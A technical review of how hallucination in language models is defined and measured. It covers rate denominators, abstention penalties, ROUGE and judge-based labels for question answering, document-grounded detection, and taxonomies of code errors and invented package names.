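Some outputs are supported and true but still misleading. Van Deemter borrows the example of a man who boasts of his permanent job without mentioning that his employer is almost bankrupt. A logic of beliefs and intentions can describe such half-truths, but no existing entailment system could detect them. Van Deemter recommends that language researchers work with logicians and pay more attention to vagueness and to what a sentence implies.

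### Training data as the source

Bang and colleagues define an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data and that the input neither supports nor refutes. An intrinsic hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the input. They treat factuality separately.

Their example is a model whose training data end in September 2023. Asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, it answers Tokyo. The answer is false, because Paris hosted the Games that summer, but it isn't a hallucination, because it matches what the model learned. If the same model describes the stock of Storyhouse, a nonexistent Hong Kong bookshop, the description is an extrinsic hallucination.

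Bang and colleagues avoid van Deemter's problem with contradictions by accepting support from any part of the training data. But if some web pages in the data repeat the leaflet's misprint, a model could give either 1889 or 1899 as the tower's opening year without being counted as hallucinating.

The new definitions also change what the older labels mean. In the earlier example of a bridge closure, the added £2 million repair cost was an extrinsic error under the older definitions. Bang and colleagues call content intrinsic hallucination when the input does not support it, so the same addition could now be labelled intrinsic. Percentages of intrinsic and extrinsic errors are therefore not comparable between the old and new definitions, even for the same summaries.

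Two widely cited surveys from 2023 kept hallucination as one broad term. Huang and colleagues divided it into faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with instructions, context or the output's own logic, and factuality hallucinations, which contradict or invent facts about the world. Zhang and colleagues distinguished conflicts with the user's input, with the model's earlier output and with world knowledge. The Tokyo answer is a hallucination under both schemes.

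The best argument for the narrow definition is that the two problems have different remedies. Training a model to decline when unsure reduces invented content but teaches it no new facts. Giving the model access to current documents would correct the Tokyo answer. A developer who sees only a combined error rate can't tell which remedy to try. Bang and colleagues add that people may dispute what is true, whereas the training data are a fixed standard.

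The best argument for the broad definition is that users can act on it. Someone who books travel using an outdated fact is misled whether or not the fact was once correct. Users can look up the current fact but generally cannot inspect the training data.

Bang and colleagues could not inspect the training data of every model they tested, so for their short-answer test, PreciseWikiQA, they used Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models had learned from it. A language model wrote 5,000 questions from Wikipedia pages and a reference answer to each. A second model judged whether the tested model had declined to answer and, if not, whether its answer was correct. In checks on samples, 97.2% of the reference answers were right, and the judge was about 96% accurate.

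This procedure is much the same as a factuality test. The definition mainly affects the choice of questions, which must cover things the model should have learned, and the choice of evidence. In a companion test of long answers, Bang and colleagues checked claims only against Wikipedia, because a web search could bring in facts newer than the training data. The narrow definition is therefore more useful for tracing causes than for deciding whether a given answer is wrong.

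Other researchers have adopted it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows Augenstein and colleagues (2024), who had also separated hallucination from factuality. The paper combines three HalluLens tests with RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on retrieved documents.

### What a hallucination rate is a percentage of

Two evaluators who agree on every verdict can still report different rates. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines 30. Later its developer teaches it 20 of the answers it lacked, so it now answers 80 correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines 10.

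| Wrong answers as a share of | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 10 / 100 = 10% | 10 / 100 = 10% |
| Answers given | 10 / 70 = 14% | 10 / 90 = 11% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 10 / 40 = 25% | 10 / 20 = 50% |

The model makes the same ten mistakes both times, but one rate stays the same, one falls and one doubles, because each divides the mistakes by a different total. Mistakes as a share of all questions show how often a user will get a wrong answer. As a share of answers given, the measure Bang and colleagues use in PreciseWikiQA, they show how far to trust the answers the model gives. As a share of questions not answered correctly, they show how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one.

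Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses this last measure in AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The current version has 3,000 questions, and a language model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page gives the formula:

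hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The lowest rates on the page are 4%, for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores abstentions. If it is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, as its scale suggests, Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Those wrong answers make up about 13% of the answers it gave, but roughly 57% of the 21% of questions it did not get right. A reader who saw only the 57% might conclude that more than half of its answers were invented.

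A model that knows slightly more can appear much less honest when judged by its hallucination rate. On the original 6,000 questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Claude Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). As a share of all questions, the models gave wrong answers to about 24% and 22% respectively, a gap of about two points rather than nine. Their net scores were the same.

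Other recent changes were larger. Claude Opus 5 gained seven points of accuracy over Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%, which Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed to the model answering more often when uncertain. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. Its accuracy rose only modestly, so much of that improvement must have come from guessing less often.

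A model does not need much knowledge to have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's current list, at 8%. Another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, ranked first on an earlier version of the list, at 1%. Such models probably do well by declining to answer most of the questions.

The usual rate for summaries is the share of claims that the source does not support. Its denominator depends on how many claims the model makes, whereas an evaluator fixes the number of questions in a test. If a summary makes five claims and one is unsupported, the rate is 20%. If the model adds five obvious but supported claims, the rate falls to 10%, even though the unsupported claim is still there.

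A model can also raise its share of supported claims by writing less. Bang and colleagues therefore combined that share, for long answers, with a measure of how many supported claims each answer contains, up to 32. Claude 3 Haiku had a larger share of supported claims than Qwen2.5 14B (65% against 53%), but Qwen had the higher combined score (60 against 59) because it made more supported claims.

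Artificial Analysis uses the word "hallucination" for different errors, measured against different ground truths, in AA-Omniscience and in a test of legal work. The legal test checks memos and other documents against the case files. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* counts as hallucinations contradictions of the files, content wrongly attributed to them, and specific claims about the matter that have no basis in them. The check does not cover citations to case law or statutes. It produces a count of hallucinations per task rather than a percentage, and one material hallucination reduces the task's main score to zero.

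### Whether abstention is an error

Bang and colleagues' benchmark could count the same wording of a refusal as wrong in one test and right in another. In PreciseWikiQA they call abstention a "false refusal", because the model should have learned the answer. In another test they ask about invented things, such as the Storyhouse bookshop or an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*, and the model is right only if it declines to describe them.

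In van Deemter's terms, an abstention resembles a tautology, since it adds nothing false but omits everything the user asked for. In Artificial Analysis's measures, an abstention counts as a failure in the accuracy figure, has no effect on the net score and lowers the hallucination rate. The company weights accuracy at 10% and the share of non-hallucinations at 5% in its overall index of model intelligence.

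These choices can reverse a ranking. The table compares two 2024 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, on PreciseWikiQA. The last two rows are calculated from the percentages that Bang and colleagues published.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 53% | 9% |
| Abstentions | 4% | 83% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 45% | 48% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 43% | 8% |
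| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 91% | 9% |

GPT-4o looks slightly more reliable than Llama if abstentions are left out of the denominator, and far less reliable if they are included. Both rankings are valid. They differ because Llama abstained so often that it gave few answers, and therefore few wrong ones.

An evaluator can make the choice explicit by setting a penalty, w, for each wrong answer:

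score = correct answers − w × wrong answers

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses w points and an abstention scores zero, a model gains on average by answering when its probability of being right is greater than w / (1 + w). With no penalty, it should always guess. With a penalty of 1, it should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong, and with a penalty of 9, only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

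If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, GPT-4o scores about 9 points per 100 questions on PreciseWikiQA and Llama scores about 1. If a wrong answer loses 2 points, they score about −34 and −8. Llama ranks above GPT-4o once the penalty exceeds about 1.25 points.

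## What happens when these metrics are applied to question answering?

Many questions have a reference answer of only one or two words, so checking an answer seems easier than checking a summary. Researchers therefore adopted ROUGE, a word-overlap metric for summaries, to label answers as right or wrong. They use these labels as the ground truth for testing hallucination detectors, which run without the reference answers, so a detector can score well by reproducing ROUGE's labeling errors.

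Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured how much the choice of labels matters. They tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA (trivia) and SQuAD (longer, more complex questions). They gave the models no documents and told them to answer as briefly as possible.

The study compared six detectors. Perplexity and length-normalised entropy use the probabilities the model gave to its own words. Semantic entropy measures how much the model's answers vary in meaning across ten attempts at the same question. EigenScore, LogDet and eRank compute statistics of the model's internal activations.

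Janiak and colleagues scored each detector against two sets of labels. For the first set, they counted an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score was below 0.3, a threshold from earlier studies. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. For the second set, the language model GPT-4o mini compared each answer with the reference and labeled it correct, incorrect or a refusal, and refusals counted as hallucinations.

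The table gives the AUROC of each of the six detectors, averaged over the three question sets. The last row is a baseline that uses only answer length, rating longer answers as more suspect.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
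| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

All six detectors did worse on Mistral's answers with the judge's labels than with ROUGE-based labels. On Llama's answers, three did worse and three did better, though not all by a clear margin, so ROUGE doesn't inflate every result.

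The largest drop was in perplexity's score on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues call this a drop of 45.9%, but they divided the difference by the lower score. Divided by the starting score, the drop is 31.5%. Both percentages are measured from zero, but guessing scores 0.5, so perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over chance.

### Which labels were right?

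Three annotators judged 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions, with a kappa of 0.799. ROUGE and the judge each caught 95.7% of the answers that the annotators considered wrong, but ROUGE had a precision of 0.401 and the judge 0.736. These figures correspond to each method catching 67 of 70 wrong answers, with ROUGE also wrongly flagging 100 of the 130 correct answers and the judge 24. Janiak and colleagues write at one point that ROUGE has high precision and misses many hallucinations, but their own figures show that it has low precision and misses few.

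The sample also makes ROUGE look worse than it usually is, because Janiak and colleagues deliberately chose many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. Across all the questions, ROUGE's precision against the judge's labels was 0.63 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama. Those figures assume the judge is right, so they can't replace human labels on a random sample. But they suggest that 0.401 is a poor estimate of how often ROUGE's flags are right in ordinary use.

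### Why correct answers fail

One of the questions was when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer was "1813". A model replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." One of its 12 words matches, so precision is 1/12. The whole reference appears in the answer, so recall is 1. The ROUGE-L score is their harmonic mean:

2 × (1/12) × 1 / (1/12 + 1) = 2/13 ≈ 0.15

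This is below 0.3, so ROUGE labels a correct answer as a hallucination. More generally, an n-word answer that contains the whole r-word reference scores 2r / (n + r). A correct answer therefore fails if it is longer than five words when the reference is one word, or longer than 11 when the reference is two.

The metric can also pass a wrong answer. When the reference was "24 episodes" and a model answered "23 episodes", one of the two words matched. The answer scored 0.5, which was enough to pass.

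Summaries and their references are usually of similar length, so a fixed threshold is less of a problem in summarization. In question answering, the same threshold partly measures whether the model answered in a full sentence. ROUGE labeled 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers correct, while the judge labeled 39.0% correct. With five short example answers in the prompt, the figures were 20.9% and 35.8%. The judge's estimate of accuracy fell slightly, but ROUGE's nearly tripled, probably because Mistral copied the format of the examples.

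Lowering the threshold still leaves ROUGE-L in limited agreement with human labels. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) labelled 900 answers by hand and searched for the ROUGE-L threshold that best reproduced their labels. The best threshold was between 0.03 and 0.07, depending on the model that wrote the answers, whereas the detector studies they reviewed used 0.3 or 0.5. Even then, kappa was only 0.40–0.48. ROUGE-L also missed more errors than it falsely flagged, the reverse of its usual pattern. On Llama's answers, for example, it missed 70 errors and raised 15 false alarms.

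Another remedy is lexical match, which Malin and colleagues describe as common in question answering. It accepts any answer that contains the reference, so it would accept the sentence about 1813 and reject "23 episodes". However, it would still reject a correct synonym, and it would accept "Paris, founded in 1887" as the capital of France despite the false date.

Other metrics for generated text did no better. Janiak and colleagues tested four of them against the judge's labels, including SummaC, the entailment metric for summaries, and BERTScore, which compares word meanings rather than exact words. When the prompt contained no examples, ROUGE had a higher AUROC than all four, 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral. ROUGE therefore ranks answers fairly well, and much of the problem comes from using a fixed threshold to turn the ranking into labels.

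### Answer length as a detector

ROUGE gives long answers low scores, so a detector can predict ROUGE's labels by measuring length. In the table above, answer length has a higher AUROC than all six detectors under ROUGE's labels, for both models. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, length has an AUROC of 0.934 under ROUGE's labels but only 0.634 under the judge's.

Length still partly predicts which answers the judge labels wrong, because wrong answers tend to be longer. Janiak and colleagues suggest that a model adds context to keep a wrong answer coherent, and that one mistake leads to others. Length performed about as well as several more complex detectors, but not as well as the best one. With five examples in the prompt, the average length of ten answers to the same question had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral. Semantic entropy scored higher for both models (0.77 and 0.73),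 while EigenScore scored lower for Mistral (0.69).

Some detectors may be measuring length indirectly. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Janiak and colleagues also duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers, which made them longer without adding information. The reported AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four duplications.

Wrong answers are longer, so even a useful detector can correlate with length. Researchers can separate the effect of length from that of correctness by comparing answers that are equally correct. *The First Token Knows* (2026) does this for a detector that uses the model's confidence at the start of its answer. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the detector's correlation with length was −0.16 for Llama, but −0.02 after controlling for correctness. On TriviaQA, a correlation of about −0.18 remained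 after this control, so the detector responded slightly to length itself there.

### What the judge has to count as an error

If a language model replaces ROUGE, the evaluation still needs a definition of what counts as an error. For example, if the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was published and the reference answer is "1813", a model told to flag everything the reference doesn't support will flag the added statement that Jane Austen wrote the book, even though it is true.

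Valjakka and colleagues measured the size of this effect. They used 900 answers from three small models that each answered the same 300 questions. An annotator labelled an answer as a hallucination if it contradicted the reference or contained a specific false detail, looking up facts when necessary. A second annotator also labelled 300 of the answers, and agreement between the two had a kappa of 0.81.

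Seven language models then judged the answers with different prompts. One prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and told the judge not to use outside knowledge. Another said that a claim missing from the reference does not contradict it, and that correct additions are acceptable. The table gives the kappa between the annotator and each of two judges.

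| Judge | Answers by | "Not supported" prompt | "False or contradicted" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Llama 3 8B | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | Gemma 2 9B | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mistral 7B | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Llama 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemma 2 9B | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.71 |

GPT-5.4 arguably followed the "not supported" prompt when it flagged 144 of Mistral's 147 correct answers. Claude Opus 4.7 did much better with the same prompt, apparently because it applied the wording less literally. Both models are capable, so an evaluator can't assume that a strong judge will use the intended definition.

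The annotator followed almost the same rule as the better prompt, so some improvement was inevitable. But the better prompt was also longer and more structured, which could have helped by itself. Valjakka and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini. Changing only the definition in the short prompt raised kappa from 0.41 to 0.71, while adding structure to the new definition raised it only to 0.74.

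Entailment metrics have the same problem, even though they use no prompt. Valjakka and colleagues tested a classifier that checked whether the reference entailed the answer. Using the usual threshold of 0.5, it flagged 468 of the 499 correct answers (94%), because a one-word reference can hardly entail a full sentence.

Judges also have more trouble with longer answers. With the better prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (roughly, words or parts of words) and on 18–19% of complete answers of at least 96 tokens. Results on short answers are therefore weak evidence of how well a judge will handle a paragraph.

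### From one dataset to another

In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether metrics keep their accuracy across datasets. They compared word overlap, similarity of meaning, trained classifiers, a question-answering metric called Q², a language-model judge and a combination of several metrics on four datasets of dialogue and question answering. For two of these datasets, they generated new responses with 37 models ranging from 125 million to 70 billion parameters.

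The comparison with existing labels used the other two datasets, Begin and HaluEval, whose responses came from earlier models. Begin contains human-labeled chatbot replies from three collections, and each reply should follow a supplied text. HaluEval contains questions and dialogues with correct responses and false ones that ChatGPT was asked to write.

The table shows weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for faulty and correct responses, weighted by how common each is. Random guessing scores about 0.50–0.56. Critic is a classifier trained on dialogue, and the judge is GPT-4o mini, which Kulkarni and colleagues call GPT-4. The last column is calculated from the share of faulty responses in each dataset.

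| Dataset | Critic | Judge | Q² | Flagging every response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin, CMU-DoG | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Begin, TopicalChat | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Begin, Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| HaluEval, questions | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.33 |

Critic scored 0.74–0.83 on the three Begin datasets and 0.49–0.53 on HaluEval. This drop is not clear evidence of a failure to transfer, because only the Begin result on Wizard of Wikipedia shows that Critic could tell faulty responses from good ones. In the other two datasets, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, more than 80% of the responses were faulty, so flagging every response would score 0.75 and 0.74, respectively. Critic flagged 96% and 97% of them and scored about the same.

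Critic did just as badly on HaluEval's dialogues as on its question answering, so question answering alone can't explain the failure. The way ChatGPT wrote the false responses may have mattered more than the task.

Another metric, UniEval's consistency evaluator, flagged all but one of the 2,950 responses in CMU-DoG and all but one of the 3,805 in TopicalChat. Kulkarni and colleagues noticed this only when they counted the responses each metric had flagged. The evaluator scored 0.75 and 0.74 on those datasets, but 0.36 on HaluEval's questions.

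The judge had the best average, 0.74, just ahead of the combined metric at 0.73. The judge's main advantage was that it beat random guessing on every dataset. Malin and colleagues likewise conclude from their review that language-model evaluators usually agree most closely with people.

The metrics also scored abstention differently. Gemma models often declined to answer, which gave them poor scores for similarity to the supplied text but good scores from Critic and the judge. A developer could conclude that Gemma hallucinated either more or less than other models, depending on the metric.

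Q² had the highest score in the table, 0.87 on HaluEval's questions, though Kulkarni and colleagues chose its threshold on the same data, which favours it. Q² works like the question-answering metrics for summaries, and HaluEval includes a text that contains each answer. But Q² did badly on Begin, which also includes source texts, so having a source text isn't enough for such a metric to work.

### Answers based on a supplied document

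Summarisation diagnostics should transfer most easily to questions that a model must answer from a supplied document. As in summarisation, the ground truth is a source text, so an evaluator can split the answer into claims and check each one against the document. The evaluator can also count true but unsupported claims as errors, because the user wants only what the document supports. Valjakka and colleagues exempt this kind of task from their criticism for the same reason.

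HaluEval is a poor test of this, because its false answers are easy to recognise by their wording. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 on it from a simple comparison of word use that required no access to the model. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a trained detector had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval but only 0.66–0.67 on two datasets of errors that models made in ordinary use.

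One of those datasets was their own, TRIVIA+, which contains 3,224 answers by three models, with source documents of up to 94,000 characters. Annotators labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary, and an answer counted as unfaithful if any sentence was contradicted or not mentioned. The task was hard for people too, with individual annotators right about 77% of the time after training, so Chen and colleagues combined the votes of several.

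They also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge on HaluEval and three datasets of naturally occurring errors. Its F1 was 0.825 on HaluEval and below 0.7 on the others. But F1 depends on the base rate, which varied widely across the datasets. The base rates and specificities in the table are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Dataset | Base rate of errors | F1 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
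|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions | 50% | 0.825 | 87% | 76% |
| RAGTruth questions | 18% | 0.617 | 86% | 79% |
| TRIVIA+ | 35% | 0.694 | 82% | 71% |
| Dolly | 43% | 0.651 | 66% | 73% |

On RAGTruth, the judge caught almost the same share of errors as on HaluEval and raised slightly fewer false alarms per correct answer. Its F1 was lower because errors were rarer in RAGTruth. A user would still notice the low precision, since about half the flags were wrong. The judge did somewhat worse on TRIVIA+ and clearly worse on Dolly, which has data for only 100 questions.

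Other detectors' performance fell much more. SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with other answers a model gives to the same question, had an F1 of 0.87 on HaluEval and 0.34 on RAGTruth, where it flagged about four in five answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detectors, most of which use a model's internal activations or its repeated answers. On RAGTruth, all had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) also reports close to random performance for such detectors on data unlike their training data.

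These results suggest that comparing an answer with its document transfers better than checking the model for signs of uncertainty. They don't show that splitting the answer into claims helps, because the judge gave a single verdict on each answer. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also dates from 2024, and the newer judges that Valjakka and colleagues tested judged only closed-book answers.

Long documents remain difficult for both the judge and the trained detector on TRIVIA+. The judge's F1 fell from 0.71 on documents of less than 1,000 characters to 0.62 on those of more than 5,000, and the trained detector's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. A lower base rate among the long documents could explain part of both drops.

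Reading long documents takes a lot of work, so researchers are tempted to let a judge produce the labels as well. Chen and colleagues tested this. A version of the judge with a few examples in its prompt had an F1 of 0.93 against the original judge's labels, but 0.69 against human labels. The two versions made many of the same mistakes, which counted as correct answers when the original judge's labels were the standard.

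## What has to change before hallucination can describe errors in code?

A check for unsupported content suits summaries, which should add nothing to their source, but it would flag nearly every line of a correct program. A request for the lowest price in a list, for example, doesn't mention the loops, variable names or libraries a program might use to find it. Intrinsic errors, which contradict the source, are easier to apply to code because a program can still contradict its request. Researchers also had to decide what else a program can contradict, and whether a model that makes a programming mistake has hallucinated at all.

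### Conflicts with the request, the code and the facts

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adapted to code the three types of text hallucination from Yue Zhang and colleagues' 2023 survey. Conflicts with the user's input became requirement conflicts, such as a function that multiplies numbers when the user asked for their sum. Conflicts with the model's earlier output became code inconsistencies, such as a variable the program uses but never defines. Conflicts with facts about the world became knowledge hallucinations, which include calls to functions that a library doesn't have.

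Liu and colleagues wanted to distinguish failures to retain or recall information from logic errors. Readers can rarely tell from the finished program which occurred, so the researchers count only explicit conflicts as hallucinations, meaning those a reader can see without working through the logic. In one task, the user defined a number sequence whose second term was 3. A program that set this term to 1 contained a hallucination. Another program had the right starting values but tried to read a later term before calculating it, which they consider an ordinary logic error. They also exclude syntax errors and programs that meet only some of the requirements.

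This rule removes most of the extrinsic category, because an addition is an error only if it conflicts with something. But Liu and colleagues also added "useless statements", a type with no clear counterpart in summaries. These statements never run or don't affect the result, so a program that contains them may still work correctly.

The list of hallucination types came from 3,120 Python and Java programs that five models wrote as solutions to short exercises or as functions in real projects. Two experts derived the types from 500 programs, and ten programmers labelled the rest, with two people labelling each program. Kappas between pairs of annotators were 0.76–0.96, much higher than the 0.39 that crowd workers reached on FRANK's error types. The annotators had programming experience and could see a correct solution and the test results, so the higher agreement doesn't prove that the types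 are clearer. The annotators found hallucinations in 1,134 programs. About 40% of the hallucinations were requirement conflicts, 35% concerned knowledge and 25% were code inconsistencies.

In *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar division by open coding, deriving types from examples instead of starting with a fixed list. Six models made ten attempts at each of 230 Python tasks from real projects. Two of the researchers drafted the types by comparing the attempts at 23 tasks with correct code, and three volunteers labelled the rest. The paper's account of the labelling gives no figure for agreement between labellers, so it is hard to judge how consistently other people would apply the types.

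The main types of hallucination that Zhang and colleagues report are task requirement conflicts (44%), factual knowledge conflicts (32%) and project context conflicts (25%). The shares look similar to those of Liu and colleagues, but the types are broader. Task requirement conflicts include logic bugs and missing functions, along with violations of requirements that users rarely state, such as security and speed.

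They also changed the meaning of "context" from the model's own earlier output to the project's other files, settings and installed software, most of which the model could not see. A context conflict in code therefore often has a different cause from one in summarisation, where the model has received the document it contradicts.

### Failures when the program runs

Tian, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *CodeHalu*, stopped comparing the output with a source and ran it instead. They define a code hallucination as plausible-looking code that doesn't run as expected or doesn't meet the requirements. They ran programs by 17 models on exercises from a collection called APPS and recorded failures that recurred across models. Team members then sorted 18 patterns of failure into four types:

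- **Mapping:** the program mishandles data, for example by reading a position that doesn't exist in a list.
- **Naming:** it uses an undefined variable or imports a nonexistent module.
- **Resource:** it runs out of memory or exceeds a numerical limit.
- **Logic:** it returns the wrong result, or the code is incoherent.

Tian and colleagues checked the classification with a questionnaire. The 16 respondents with enough experience rated it 91%, which is evidence that it seems reasonable but not that people would apply it consistently. The classification drops the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic errors, so a wrong result is a logic hallucination whether the model misread the request or miscalculated.

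In *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) merged the classifications in earlier papers, including the three above, without labelling any new programs. They sorted errors by their visible effects into syntactic errors, which stop the program from being read; runtime errors, which make it crash; functional errors, which make it do the wrong thing; and quality problems, such as security weaknesses and wasted memory. Lee and colleagues argue that visible effects are a more objective basis than causes because they don't depend on a model's design or training data. But developers can't learn much from these labels about what went wrong inside the model.

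### One function under four schemes

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the lowest price in a list, leaving out negative prices. A model writes this:

```python
from pricetools_lite import sort_prices

def lowest_price(prices):
    return sort_prices(prices)[0]
```

In this example, no package called `pricetools_lite` exists. The function also fails to exclude negative prices and would crash on an empty list, which has no first item. The table applies each scheme's definitions to these faults.

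| Fault | Liu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Tian and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented package | Knowledge hallucination | Project context conflict | Naming | Runtime |
| Negative prices left in | Not a hallucination (incomplete program) | Task requirement conflict | Logic | Functional |
| Crash on an empty list | Not a hallucination (logic error) | Task requirement conflict, or factual knowledge conflict if the missing check counts as misuse of a library | Mapping | Runtime, or functional as a missed special case |

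All four schemes count the invented package as a hallucination, but they put it in different categories. Zhang and colleagues have a category for library knowledge, yet they list their example of a missing package under conflicts with the project's environment.

The negative prices are harder to classify. Liu and colleagues exclude programs that cover only some of the requirements, but an annotator could argue that returning a negative price explicitly contradicts the request. The crash resembles their example of a program that reads a term too early, so they would probably call it a logic error.

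The schemes also differ in how many hallucinations they count. Liu and colleagues would probably count one, while Zhang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues would count three. Under the execution-based scheme, the program stops at the import, so the first run reveals only the naming fault. The others appear once someone replaces the invented package with a working one. A hallucination count for code therefore means little unless the evaluator names the scheme and, if the scheme runs the program, states whether anyone repaired the first fault.

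### Invented package names

An invented package is the closest counterpart in code to an extrinsic error. The source here is a registry, a public list of packages that programmers can install, such as PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript or crates.io for Rust. An evaluator judges one package name at a time and can check it without interpreting the program. HALoGEN (Ravichander et al.) includes a check of this kind.

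An extrinsic error in a summary may still be true, but nobody can install a package from a registry that doesn't list it. The main exceptions are private packages and modules in the user's own project, which can exist without appearing in any public registry.

In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) applied this check to Rust, whose packages are called crates. They gave six models 2,794 programming tasks from Stack Overflow, GitHub and descriptions of popular crates. A parser extracted 48,494 crate names from the answers, and 10,779 of them (22%) were missing from a list of crates on crates.io, Rust's built-in crates and known alternative names. The rate ranged from 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 27% for Claude 4 Opus.

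About 45% of these names belonged to real modules, which are named sections inside a crate. Zheng and colleagues believe the models mistook them for separate crates. The most common was `thread`, part of Rust's standard library. If the same share holds for the six-model comparison, only about 12% of the extracted names were neither known crates nor known modules.

Even that figure may be too high. The parser treats a name before a double colon as a possible crate, so it would extract `thread` from a correct program that imports `std::thread` and then writes `thread::spawn`. The ten most frequent "crates" also include `trefcell`, `tu32` and `thashset`, which look like the Rust names `RefCell`, `u32` and `HashSet` with a stray "t", perhaps left over from a tab character. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the parser may misread some identifiers as crates.

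Parsing errors might also help explain why the rate barely varied between models. It was 20.4% for the version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 billion parameters and 20.1% for the one with 32 billion. Zheng and colleagues suggest instead that the models had seen too little Rust in training for extra size to help. Changing the randomness of the output had no significant effect, and asking models to check their own crate names lowered the rate by only two or three percentage points.

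They also report that 86% of the absent names, excluding modules, were within five single-character changes of a real crate, which they take as a sign that models drift towards plausible variants. Five changes is a loose limit. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, abandoned a limit of two for Python and JavaScript because those registries contain so many names that 81 of 104 invented names were that close to a real one.

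The lookup changed Churilov's own results. The study tested five models from late 2025 and early 2026, each on about 40,000 Python and JavaScript prompts. Earlier versions of the paper used old package lists and reported that 4.6–6.1% of package mentions were invented. Checking the live registries and removing false positives lowered this to 3.6–5.0%. The largest correction concerned valid import statements whose module name differs from the package name. For example, Python programmers install `PyYAML` but write `import yaml`, so a detector that confuses the two names flags correct code.

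The choice of denominator also changes how the models rank. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names per package mention (5.0%) but the lowest share of responses containing an invented name (2.2%), because it declined to answer or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts.

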